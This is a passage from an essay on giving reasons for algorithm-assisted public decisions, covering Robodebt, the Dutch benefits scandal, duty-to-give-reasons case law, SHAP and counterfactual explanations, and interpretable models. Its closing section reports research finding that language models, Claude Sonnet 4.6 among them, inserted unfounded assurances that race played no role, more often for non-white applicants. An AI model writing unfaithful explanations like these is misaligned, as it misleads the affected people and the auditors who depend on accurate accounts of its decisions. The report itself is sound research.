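The royal commission concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, it referred individuals to several bodies for further investigation. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) brought together one set of these inquiries, which examined 16 current and former officials. ACOSS, the national body for community services, reports that they found 97 breaches of the public service's code of conduct by 12 people. Two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches. Leon said she stood by her actions to get definitive legal advice and end the scheme. According to AAP's *Robodebt officials lost their way and broke the rules*, the inquiries found that no single person was accountable for Robodebt but that many individual failures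 had added up.

SBS reported that four people who still worked in the public service received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands. There was no procedure for punishing people who had left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that the public service could make a formal disciplinary declaration against former officials. Campbell and Leon still had to disclose the findings if they applied for government work.

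The royal commission had also referred Morrison and five officials, including Campbell, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption commission at first decided not to investigate, but reconsidered after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. On 11 March 2026 it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

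Both findings concern misleading other public bodies. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at the Department of Human Services, told officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew it would. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the cabinet committee, because by then he may have come to believe that no new law was necessary. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the Department of Social Services, left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first reply to the Ombudsman in 2017. When he pressed for it, she misled him about why her department no longer thought the law had to change.

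Neither finding is about raising debts against hundreds of thousands of people without proper evidence. Re-examining the whole scheme was not the National Anti-Corruption Commission's job. Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner who led the investigation, agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration", but pointed out that maladministration is not necessarily corrupt conduct.

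She did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors either, though she wrote that a referral would have been appropriate if there had been enough admissible evidence. Both had made important admissions to her investigation, but a criminal court could not use these against them. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that this is a deliberate bargain. The law lets an anti-corruption commission override the privilege against self-incrimination to find out what happened, and in return prevents witnesses' answers from being used to convict them, which can make it harder to punish the officials it questions.

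In 2017, the benefits agency took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account although she had agreed to a payment plan. In Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), she called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

### The minister's defence

Kilgour cleared Morrison because he had relied on his department. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission, and ministers on the committee worked mainly from the finance department's summaries. She accepted that a minister working at that speed would not normally recheck whether a proposal needed new legislation.

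Parent A's caseworker could offer a similar defence for signing a recommendation she had no time to check. But Morrison was not dealing with a black box, and he could have compared the proposal with the document he had signed a month earlier, which stated that the law would have to change. Kilgour thought it improbable that he had noticed the inconsistency. She thought that if he had asked about it, his department would probably have assured him that the scheme was lawful, because some of its officials had changed their minds by then. If so, asking the department would probably not have stopped Robodebt. Somebody would have had to request independent legal advice, which Kilgour thought would very likely have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law.

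### Nobody responsible, or nobody punished

Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action over Robodebt in 2021. He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaged income was an unreliable basis for debts, but that it was "quite another thing" to prove that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

Under Baum and colleagues' standard, responsibility depends on what a person was in a position to know. By that standard, many people were responsible for Robodebt, and there was no responsibility gap at the top. The sanctions applied more narrowly. A corruption finding generally required dishonesty or a breach of public trust, disciplinary penalties applied only to people still in their jobs, and a conviction would have required admissible evidence of a crime. A retired official who should have known that averaging was wrong, but honestly did not, faced none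 of these sanctions.

For many of the individual debts, however, no official had looked at the evidence and concluded that the person owed that amount, so no official could give reasons for that conclusion. Punishing more senior managers would have addressed their failure to stop the scheme, but it would not have supplied those reasons.

In the Netherlands, too, there were people to blame for the citizenship factor, because somebody had chosen it. Blame would be harder to assign if the model had instead learned to use a proxy for nationality, such as applicants' postcodes.

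### What opacity added

Robodebt shows that authorities can avoid accountability even when they use a simple rule rather than a black box, if they withhold explanations, ignore tribunals and mislead the Ombudsman. But the rule's simplicity did help its critics, and newspapers were reporting wrong debts within about three months of the full launch. In the Dutch case, the data protection authority published its findings on nationality in July 2020, seven years after the tax authorities had adopted the model. The tax authorities' secrecy probably explains much of the delay, and two cases are too few to show how long such discoveries usually take. Even after the newspaper reports, Robodebt continued for almost three years.

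In the Dutch case, opacity also made human review a weaker safeguard against discrimination. The reviewing official was best placed to object that a family had come under suspicion partly because of its nationality, but she did not know that it had. The authorities could still truthfully say that a person had reviewed the flagged claims. The official might not have objected even if she had known, since some of her colleagues were openly searching for people by nationality. But if she had seen citizenship listed among the reasons for a high score, she could not have pleaded ignorance.

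The Australian critics could also use payslips to prove that Robodebt was wrong about what people had earned in a given fortnight. Parent A has no such proof that an illness is serious, and would have to challenge the municipality's reasons instead.

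## What it means to give reasons for a discretionary decision

### What reasons are for

Parent A can challenge the refusal only by finding fault with the reasons for it, so the challenge depends on what the municipality has to include in them. In most legal systems, authorities have a *duty to give reasons* for at least some decisions. Ankestyrelsen's *At skrive en afgørelse* (2020), the appeals board's handbook for municipal caseworkers, lists four functions of reasons: they show the citizen the basis for the decision, help ensure that this basis is relevant and sufficient, help the citizen decide whether to appeal, and enable the appeals body to judge whether the decision is sound.

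Having to write down reasons may improve a decision even if nobody appeals, because the official may notice that her grounds are weak. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, the English Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because a judge had preferred one side's expert witnesses without explaining why. Lord Justice Henry said that a duty to give reasons "concentrates the mind". *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes the same expectation of courts generally, that written reasons will make judges think more carefully and keep more closely to the law. But an official can also make up her mind first and look for reasons afterwards, and a caseworker with six minutes for a file may just paste in a standard paragraph.

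Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, offer another justification by quoting the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argues that unreasoned authority treats a person as "a mere object of the law or political power". On this view, the municipality owes Parent A reasons because Parent A can understand and judge them, even if the refusal is correct and an appeal would be hopeless.

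### Two letters to Parent A

Suppose that Parent A's child has had attacks of breathing trouble for more than a year, and that the doctors have not settled on a diagnosis. The municipality could send a short letter:

> Under the Child's Act, your child must have a serious illness that is also chronic or long-term. After an overall assessment of the information in the case, we find that your child's illness is not serious within the meaning of the Act. We therefore refuse your application for compensation for lost earnings. You may appeal within four weeks.

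Or it could send a longer one:

> You do not have a right to compensation for lost earnings because we find that your child's illness is long-term but not serious. We regard an illness as serious if it has grave consequences for a child's daily life. Your child has been in hospital four times this year, for six nights in all, and this counts in your favour. But we have given more weight to how your child managed between attacks. From January until you took your child out of nursery in May, your child attended on 72 of 80 days and joined in the same activities as the other children. According to the hospital, the only treatment your child needs between attacks is an inhaler, which nursery staff can give. You told us that your child sleeps badly and is often too tired to play. The nursery and the hospital do not mention this, so we have not given it decisive weight. Your child does not have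 a diagnosis, but we have not counted this against you. We made this decision under the Child's Act and the 2024 guidance, and enclose the relevant passages. You may appeal to us within four weeks, by telephone or in writing. We will then look at the case again and send it to the national appeals board if we do not change our decision.

Both letters cite the law and identify the condition the claim failed to meet. The short one gives no facts about the child, so Parent A cannot tell how the municipality reached its conclusion. The long one broadly follows the handbook's structure, in which the caseworker gives her assessment, the facts that mattered most and the legal requirements, then responds to the citizen's arguments. Ankestyrelsen tells caseworkers to explain why they gave no weight to something the citizen thinks important. If they have adopted a particular reading of an unclear word,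 they should explain that too.

The long letter gives Parent A several things to dispute. The nursery's attendance figures may be wrong, or the municipality may have missed a night in another hospital. Parent A also has a good argument about the tiredness, because a Danish municipality is responsible for making sure it has enough information, and this one seems to have discounted the tiredness without asking a doctor. The letter may therefore be an adequate statement of reasons and still reveal a decision that the appeals board ought to overturn, which gives an authority a motive to prefer the short letter.

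### A reason applies to more than one case

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer points out that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. Someone who gives a reason is therefore committed, at least provisionally, to reaching the same result in other cases where the reason applies.

If the municipality tells Parent A that it refused the claim because the child has no diagnosis, it commits itself to refusing every child without one, contrary to the guidance. Its honest reason in this case reveals a mistake that probably affects many others.

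The commitment is provisional because the next case may differ in a relevant way. If the municipality paid compensation last month for a child who also had four short hospital stays and an otherwise normal daily life, it should be able to name a relevant difference between that child and Parent A's. If it cannot, at least one of the two decisions is probably wrong. The short letter commits the municipality to almost nothing, because an "overall assessment" could support any result for any child.

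Parent A will find it hard to use this argument because other families' files are confidential. The handbook includes a sample reply to a citizen who has repeatedly complained that neighbours received the help he was asking for. In it, the municipality tells him that it assesses each case individually and that its duty of confidentiality prevents it from discussing the others. The appeals board is better placed to compare cases because it sees many of them and publishes decisions of principle that municipalities are expected to follow.

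Schauer recognises that this commitment can be a good reason for saying nothing. A caseworker who meets an unusual illness for the first time may be fairly sure what to do about this child but not know what general rule she would be setting. Her uncertainty about the rule is a reason to word the grounds narrowly, but Parent A still needs to know them.

### Why discretion calls for fuller reasons

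The municipality would only have to cite the rule and the child's date of birth to refuse a fixed payment for children under two. But two caseworkers could agree about the hospital stays, the nursery and the inhaler and still disagree about whether the illness is serious. If their letters listed only the law and the facts, they would differ only in the result.

One can therefore test the reasons for a discretionary decision by reversing the result and checking whether the reasons also have to change. The municipality could turn the short letter into an approval by deleting the word "not" and leaving the rest more or less as it is. In the long letter, it would also have to explain why the hospital stays now mattered more than the child's good months at nursery.

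Where a decision involves discretion, Denmark's Public Administration Act requires the authority to state the main considerations that determined how it used that discretion. Ankestyrelsen adds that legal principles and earlier practice always limit what a caseworker may consider under social legislation. According to *What's in the Box?*, the reasons must also be truthful, cover the whole decision and relate to the circumstances of the case. Standard phrases are acceptable if they meet these requirements, and the law sets no required length.

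Section 39 of the German Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to give the essential facts and legal grounds for a written decision. For a discretionary decision, the reasons should also show the considerations the authority relied on in exercising its discretion.

These stated considerations matter more because courts are reluctant to redo the weighing. ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, reports that Danish courts will not normally re-examine how an authority balanced competing considerations. A court can still check whether the municipality considered something irrelevant or overlooked something important, but it has little to review if the municipality has not disclosed what it considered.

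In EU law, the duty to give reasons is part of the right to good administration in Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The article is addressed to the EU's own institutions, so Parent A would rely on Danish law instead. But *Technische Universität München*, a 1991 case from the EU's Court of Justice, closely resembles Parent A's situation. The university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free, and the Commission refused because it believed that a European manufacturer made an equivalent. The Commission had always followed the opinion of a group of experts on such requests because it had no other source of information, but the experts lacked the necessary technical knowledge. The Court held the refusal invalid, partly because the Commission gave inadequate reasons. It said that procedural guarantees, including adequate reasons, are even more important where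 an authority has discretion.

Public authorities in the United Kingdom have no general duty to give reasons, although statutes impose one in many areas and the courts increasingly expect reasons even where none does. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), the House of Lords held that reasons in planning cases can be brief but must enable the reader to understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the main disputed issues.

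In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), a council's planning committee had approved more than 500 homes in a protected landscape, although its planning officers had recommended fewer. The Supreme Court quashed the permission because the committee had not properly explained why it disagreed with its officers about the harm to the landscape. An official who overrides a black box might similarly have to explain why. But the Dover committee could answer the arguments in its officers' report, whereas Parent A's caseworker receives only the word "refuse", without any reasons.

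The fullest recent account of adequate reasons comes from the Supreme Court of Canada in *Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to a couple later found to be Russian spies. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The Court held that the registrar had not justified reading the exception so broadly. It said that an authority must justify its decision in the reasons it gives, and that it is not enough for the decision to be justifiable. The authority must also explain more fully when a decision has severe consequences for the person. The Court added that reasons which repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and then state a conclusion rarely help a reviewing court. The short letter to Parent A would be even less helpful, since it leaves out the arguments.

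### Causes and reasons

The municipality can owe Parent A the considerations on which it based the refusal without also owing an account of how the system works. *What's in the Box?* reaches this conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A *causal explanation* describes the process that produced a decision. A *legal explanation* connects the facts of the case to the law, so that the reader can see why the decision is supposed to be lawful. The duty to give reasons requires a legal explanation.

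Olsen and his co-authors support this with an analogy. When a caseworker refuses a claim without any software, nobody expects her to provide a record of her neural activity, a psychological profile or a history of her training. Even a complete and accurate description of her brain would not tell Parent A why the illness is not serious. They argue that, for the same reason, the mathematics inside a system is irrelevant to the duty. If the supplier published every numerical weight in the model, Parent A would still not know the legal ground for the refusal.

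They are right about the list of numbers. But "weight" can also mean how much a consideration counted in the decision. We often ask human caseworkers about weight in this sense, and the long letter is largely about it. Whether a missing diagnosis tipped the system towards "refuse" is a causal question about the system. It matters a great deal legally, because a yes would show that the system was applying the wrong test. The comparison with neurons therefore justifies withholding the model's internal numbers, but not the factors that made the difference in Parent A's case.

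Several legal systems seem to draw the line roughly there. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and contributors on nine other legal systems consider an imaginary Ms Tramp, who applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority relies on it to refuse her application, saying only that a licence "would be contrary to the public interest".

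Zußner thinks the refusal would be unlawful in Austria for lack of reasons. Ms Tramp would need a clear understanding of the factors behind it, but not the program's source code. The Dutch contributors think that relying on the output alone, without adequately explaining how the authority reached its decision, would not meet the Dutch requirement to give proper reasons. French law goes further and entitles a person to ask for the parameters of an algorithm used in her case and, where applicable, how they were weighted for her.

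The German contributors, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, also consider what would follow if German law allowed a machine to exercise discretion, which it currently does not. They conclude that disclosing the source code would probably not satisfy section 39, nor would an explanation that a human had thought up separately. The authority would have to find out which factors had determined the algorithm's decision and disclose them. Here they disagree with Olsen and his co-authors, who would accept a sufficient legal explanation in ordinary language even if the algorithm remained opaque.

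### The reasons on which the authority acted

The disagreement is partly about whether good reasons are enough or must also be the authority's own. Philosophers distinguish *normative reasons*, which actually count in favour of an action, from *motivating reasons*, which are the ones a person acts on. Sarid and Ben-Zvi give the example of a lactose-intolerant woman who turns down cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. The supposed milk is her motivating reason but not a normative one, because the cake would not have harmed her.

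Normative and motivating reasons can also differ when the decision is correct. Suppose that the long letter is correct and the child's illness is not serious, but that the caseworker refused the claim only because there was no diagnosis. The child's good months at nursery are a normative reason for the refusal, but they did not motivate it. If the municipality defends the refusal by pointing to the nursery records, it is giving a good reason that the caseworker did not act on.

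American courts may judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had prevented a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation, relying on fairness principles from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the ruling and refused to uphold it on other grounds. The commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and the aims of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

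The commission had now adopted the new grounds itself, so critics could test its later decisions against them, though the managers might fairly have wondered what they had gained. If the Court had supplied the grounds, the commission would not have had to decide whether it accepted them.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the agency had given an acceptable reason, but the Supreme Court did not believe it. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court accepted that Ross could lawfully ask the question, but sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared contrived. Chief Justice Roberts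 wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions".

Sarid and Ben-Zvi take this case to show that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons rather than normative ones, which is slightly too simple because the Court also examined whether the evidence supported Ross's choice. An authority generally needs a reason that is both legally acceptable and its own. Courts rarely investigate the second requirement, and American judges normally want strong evidence of bad faith before they look behind an agency's official reasons. Ross's department had left a trail of emails, but a caseworker who copied "refuse" from the screen and then searched the file for supporting facts might leave no such record.

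Other countries vary in how far they let an authority add reasons once a case is in court. The table summarises the predictions in *Case 2*.

| Legal system | Could the authority supply its reasons in court? |
|---|---|
| Austria | No. The court would decide the licence application itself and give its own reasons |
| EU | Probably not, because people need the reasons in order to decide whether to sue |
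| Germany | Only the considerations on which it really acted. It may add to its reasons for using its discretion in a certain way, but cannot supply them if it gave none |
| Netherlands | Yes, up to a point. The court might annul the refusal but let its legal effects stand |
| United Kingdom | It could normally clarify its reasons, but not change them |
| United States | No |

The British distinction between clarifying and changing reasons comes from *Ermakov* (1996). A man had moved to London after his family suffered harassment in Greece, and Westminster council refused to house him because it was not satisfied that the harassment had taken place. He prepared his challenge against that reason, but the responsible officer then said that he had in fact believed the man and had refused because he thought the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece. The Court of Appeal rejected the new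 reason and quashed the decision.

The Dutch approach has some merit, because if the child's illness really is not serious, making the municipality start again may only delay an inevitable refusal. But the court has to be confident that the result would be the same, and in a discretionary case it seldom can be, because a caseworker who weighed the right considerations might have decided differently.

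### Decisions that nobody can explain

Sarid and Ben-Zvi use the idea of a motivating reason to answer the objection that people are black boxes too. They accept that nobody fully understands how a brain produces a decision, but they agree with Olsen and his co-authors that the law is concerned with the considerations on which the official acted, which she can usually state. She may lie or deceive herself, but other people can question her and notice when her account does not fit. Sarid and Ben-Zvi use this comparison with the brain to show what is missing when authorities rely on an inscrutable algorithm, which offers no such considerations to question. Olsen and his co-authors draw a different conclusion from the comparison, namely that authorities need not open the black box.

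Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that an authority which relies on inscrutable predictions partly fails to treat people as rational agents, since it uses the state's power against them without explaining why. They limit this claim to predictions that nobody can check independently when receiving them. This excludes face recognition, for example, because an official can compare the two faces herself. They also think that faster and more accurate decisions may often outweigh this failure, but they insist that it is still a drawback, and they reject two ways of denying this.

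Some lawyers think it is enough to explain how a system was designed, for instance what data its developers used and how they tested it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi imagine a human official who turns down a claim for benefits and refuses to say why, but is willing to explain who appointed her, under which law, and what she does to avoid bias. Her explanation may be true and reassuring, but the claimant still does not know why she turned him down.

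Another suggestion is that the authority offer the system's accuracy as its reason. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that agencies may sometimes act on *second-order reasons*, which do not bear directly on the merits of a decision. If the evidence for two policies is evenly balanced, for example, an agency may choose one because it has to act quickly. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that such an agency hides nothing, because it has no better reason to give. In their view, an inscrutable algorithm is different because it does contain reasons for its prediction, and the authority acts on them but cannot pass them on.

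This reply may overestimate the algorithm. They give the example of an algorithm that predicts what shoes a person will like from the fruit she buys for breakfast. Such a correlation could make a prediction accurate without being a consideration that a statute allows. If Parent A's system relied on something similar, the municipality would not be withholding a legal reason from Parent A, because the system would not contain one. That strengthens the objection to relying on the system's accuracy, at least where the law requires a judgement about this particular child.

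Sarid and Ben-Zvi's other argument is about society as a whole. The sociologist Max Weber described modern history as a process of *disenchantment*, in which people came to believe they could in principle understand the forces that govern their lives. Most people don't know how the tax system works, but they assume they could find out. Sarid and Ben-Zvi fear that this assumption will fail if authorities rely on inscrutable predictions in enough areas, such as benefits, bail and immigration. People would have to accept assurances that decisions were rational, though no one could show them how. Sarid and Ben-Zvi call this the "re-enchantment of the artificial". They note that some people already half-jokingly describe themselves as "blessed by the algorithm" when a website treats them well.

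They present this as a danger rather than a forecast, and admit that it is hard to identify the point where it would become real. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary dealings with a bureaucracy. People who received Robodebt notices could not understand their debts either, but journalists and tribunal members could work out what was wrong. They could not have helped in the same way without a rule to find.

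The more practical objection to both arguments is that human officials often give poor reasons. Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), a follow-up by Olsen and his co-authors, describes how a typical refusal of a social benefit sets out the rules in standard text and then states vaguely that the applicant did not meet them. They want systems to meet "the human standard of reason giving, no more, no less", and propose testing this with a blind comparison of human and machine drafts. They acknowledge that harder cases may need better explanations, and that keeping the present standard may entrench authorities' reluctance to go into detail.

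The short letter falls below what Danish law requires of human caseworkers. Even if most parents already receive something like it, and a system that produced it would leave them no less informed, that is hardly a reason to accept it from anyone. A parent who receives a formulaic letter from a caseworker who assessed the child herself can also phone and ask what she meant by "overall assessment". The caseworker may have forgotten the details or be unwilling to discuss them, but if she is helpful, she can look at the file and explain what she thought was important. A caseworker who signed because the system recommended "refuse" can look at the same file, but she will not find the reason for the system's recommendation there.

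## Whether a decision that follows a black box can have genuine reasons

Suppose the caseworker sees "refuse" on her screen, decides to refuse Parent A, and only then reads the file to write the letter. She finds the good months at nursery and the inhaler, and writes the long letter from the previous section. Every fact in it is correct, and a court would accept the reasoning. But she decided before she knew any of those facts, so it is doubtful that they were her reasons for refusing.

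Whether the caseworker's reasons are genuine depends more on what she would have done if the file had supported the opposite decision than on whether she found them after seeing the system's output. People often start with a hunch, look for grounds, and drop the hunch if they find none. If she would have overridden the system on learning that the child missed half the days at nursery, the attendance record played a real part in her decision. If she would have found something else to justify a refusal, the record is only a *rationalisation*, a ground that someone finds to defend a decision they made because of something else.

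Several municipalities could test this together by giving the same borderline file to 200 caseworkers, telling a randomly chosen half that the system recommends "refuse" and the other half that it recommends "grant". If 90 of the 100 caseworkers in the "refuse" group refused, and only 15 of the 100 in the "grant" group did, the recommendation would have made the difference for roughly 75 caseworkers in every 100. Yet all 200 might write sound letters explaining why the law permits their decision, because the file supports either result. Most of them would still have chosen that result over the alternative because of the recommendation.

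Where officials have discretion, a good justification does not prove that anybody acted on it. *What's in the Box?* cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who warns that public bodies may try to get black-box decisions past the courts with "retrospective justifications" and thinks courts should scrutinise them. An authority that wants genuine reasons could look for them in the system, ask a language model to draft them, or rely on the official to form her own.

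### Which inputs moved the score

Engineers can estimate how much each input contributed to a system's output without understanding how the system works inside. These estimates are called *feature attributions*. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method for calculating them. SHAP adapts the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors.

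Suppose Parent A's system gives each file a refusal score between 0 and 1, and displays "refuse" at 0.60 or above. In this case, two inputs affect the score: the child's lack of a diagnosis and the parent's past claims for other benefits.

| Inputs supplied to the system | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Missing diagnosis only | 0.50 |
| Past benefit claims only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

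Most systems cannot run with an input left out, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the results. The missing diagnosis adds 0.20 to the score if it is added first and 0.40 if it is added after the past claims, so its attribution is the average, 0.30. The past claims add 0.10 if they are added first and 0.30 if they are added second, so their attribution is 0.20. The two attributions add up to the whole rise in the score, from 0.30 to 0.80.

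With more inputs, the Shapley formula averages over every order in which one could add them. The attribution of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in a set *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the system receives only those inputs. The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. Twenty inputs give more than a million sets in all, so in practice the software usually works from a sample of them.

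Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that divide an output into a sum in this way, only this formula has all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the output, a missing input gets an attribution of zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

None of this explains why the illness of Parent A's child is not serious, and Olsen and his co-authors are right that a causal explanation cannot replace a legal one. They also think a causal explanation can be superfluous, but it is needed here. Whether the parent once claimed another benefit has no bearing on any of the statutory conditions, and the guidance does not allow a missing diagnosis to be decisive. Yet the attributions show that these two factors raised the score from an unremarkable 0.30 to the level of a refusal.

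Reading the refusal letters would not reveal that an irrelevant factor had influenced the decisions. Suppose 200 families have borderline claims, 100 of them have claimed benefits before, and the children in both groups are equally ill. The system recommends refusing 70 of the families with past claims and 30 of the others, and the caseworkers follow it. Because every case is borderline, they can write a defensible letter to each of the 100 families they refuse. The appeals board might uphold all 100 refusals, even though past claims, which are irrelevant, account for the 40 additional refusals in the first group.

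Somebody has to look at the numbers, but the municipality does not have to print them in Parent A's letter, where they would mostly confuse the parent. Danish law requires the stated reasons to be truthful, and if the caseworker simply followed the system, nobody can check whether the reasons are truthful without knowing what determined the score.

### When attributions mislead or conflict

Attributions can also mislead an auditor. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) show how with a two-input model in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They ask what explains the model's output of 1 when both inputs are 1.

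| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When input A is 1, the output is 1 whatever input B is, so the output cannot change unless input A does. SHAP nevertheless gives input A an attribution of 0 and input B an attribution of 0.25. The average output is 0.75, and fixing input A first raises it to 1. Fixing input B first raises the average to 1.25, and then fixing input A lowers it to 1. SHAP averages the two changes from fixing input A, which cancel out. If input A were the applicant's citizenship, an auditor who trusted the attributions would conclude that citizenship had not mattered.

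Létoffé and colleagues propose a correction that gives a set of inputs the value 1 if fixing those inputs guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise, instead of averaging outputs. In the example, this changes the attributions to 1 for input A and 0 for input B. They compared the corrected ranking of inputs with SHAP's on 11 datasets. The rankings were fairly similar on some small datasets and had almost nothing in common on some larger ones. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most important findings that rest on SHAP.

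That conclusion seems too sweeping. An input's average effect is worth measuring, but it is the wrong measure for an authority that wants to know whether an unlawful factor could have changed a family's result.

Different explanation methods also conflict. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model to the system's behaviour on cases close to the one in question. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to a system that predicts credit risk. Their lists of the ten most important inputs shared eight entries but ranked them differently, and LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they met such conflicts in their daily work. In a related online study, in 86% of responses, data scientists either fell back on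 an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), many of these conflicts are only apparent, because the methods measure different quantities and need not agree. A caseworker with two lists in front of her still needs to know which one is relevant to her question. An authority should therefore decide what it wants to measure before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever list looks better.

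The size of an attribution is also less dependable than its rank. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of sorting a numerical input into bands, as engineers might do with a child's days at nursery. The attributions changed substantially in size, but the three most important inputs stayed the same. So a municipality could more safely say that the missing diagnosis was among the main factors than that it accounted for 60% of the rise in the score.

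Explanations can also conflict because the models themselves differ, even when the explanation method is the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of their three most important inputs, and in 8% they had none of the three in common. Sex could be among the top three for a simple regression but not for a more complex model. SHAP may have described both models correctly in such cases.

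Two suppliers could therefore offer the municipality equally accurate systems that would both refuse Parent A, one mainly because of the hospital records and the other because of the past claims. The municipality would still have legal grounds for choosing between them. Because the systems could refuse the same parent on different bases, an attribution describes one supplier's model, not reasons that were already in the child's file.

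### What would have changed the recommendation

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Létoffé and colleagues define a closely related concept, the *contrastive explanation*, as a set of inputs that could alter the output if changed, where every input in the set is needed.

Parent A might find this more useful than an attribution. The score was 0.50 when SHAP used only the missing diagnosis and averaged over other parents' past claims. If half of the parents in the records have such claims, 0.50 is the average of 0.80 for a parent with past claims and 0.20 for one without. In that case, the same file without the past claims would have scored 0.20, well below the threshold. Parent A could then be told, "If you had never claimed benefits, the system would have recommended payment," which is easy to understand and can be taken to the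 appeals board.

But the municipality could choose a different explanation, perhaps that the system would also have recommended payment if the child had been in hospital seven times instead of four. That would be equally true and sound relevant, without mentioning the past claims. Many counterfactuals are usually true at once, so whoever selects them controls what Parent A learns. An authority looking for mistakes should start with the factors the law excludes and change each one to see whether the recommendation changes.

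Counterfactuals became popular partly because they can help people get a better result next time. American lenders often send rejected applicants a list of the inputs that counted most against them. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) points out that such a list can give "reasons without recourse", because changing the listed inputs would not get the applicant a loan. It proposes listing the inputs that would get the applicant a loan if changed.

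Being told what would have changed the decision helps a borrower who can pay off a credit card, but Parent A is not asking how to qualify. A parent who is told that seven hospital stays would have been enough still does not know why seven stays make an illness serious and four do not.

### Using a model that people can read

Busuioc recommends that public bodies prefer *interpretable models*, which people can follow from input to output, and draws on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In 2019 Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched it in every case could replace it. She also argued that for data in tables with meaningful columns, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones.

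The later findings on misleading and conflicting attributions strengthen her case. Suppose the municipality used a scorecard that added one point for each hospital stay and two if the child needed watching at night, and subtracted one for past benefit claims. A new caseworker would spot the deduction without having to choose between SHAP and LIME explanations.

A readable model helps only if somebody reads it. The Dutch childcare benefits model added up points for listed risk factors, but the reviewing officials did not see them.

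Interpretable models are also poorly suited to some of Parent A's file, because the doctors' letters and the nursery's notes are free text. Someone has to turn them into numbers before a scorecard can use them, and whoever decides that "often too tired to play" counts as zero points has already exercised much of the discretion. Rudin's proposal also helps the caseworker find bad reasons much more than it helps her supply good ones. She can see that four stays earn four points, but nothing in the scorecard shows her why a child with four points is not seriously ill.

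### Reasons drafted by a language model

Unlike a scorecard, a language model given the file and the guidance could write the long letter to Parent A in seconds, covering the hospital stays and the nursery records and replying to the parent's point about tiredness. But the letter may not be *faithful*, the term researchers use for a text that reflects what drove the recommendation.

Sometimes one system makes the prediction and a language model puts the explanation into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined such explanations for several datasets, including loan and law school data. The explanations seldom mentioned protected attributes such as sex or race. Outside one dataset about students, 45 of the 46 mentions were assurances that the predictive model had not used the attribute. On the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added such an assurance for 38% of non-white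 applicants and 12% of white ones.

So the applicant's race affected whether the letter included a statement that race played no role. When the researchers withheld the protected attributes from the language model, these statements almost disappeared. A municipality should delete any such statement from a draft unless somebody has tested the system and found the statement true.

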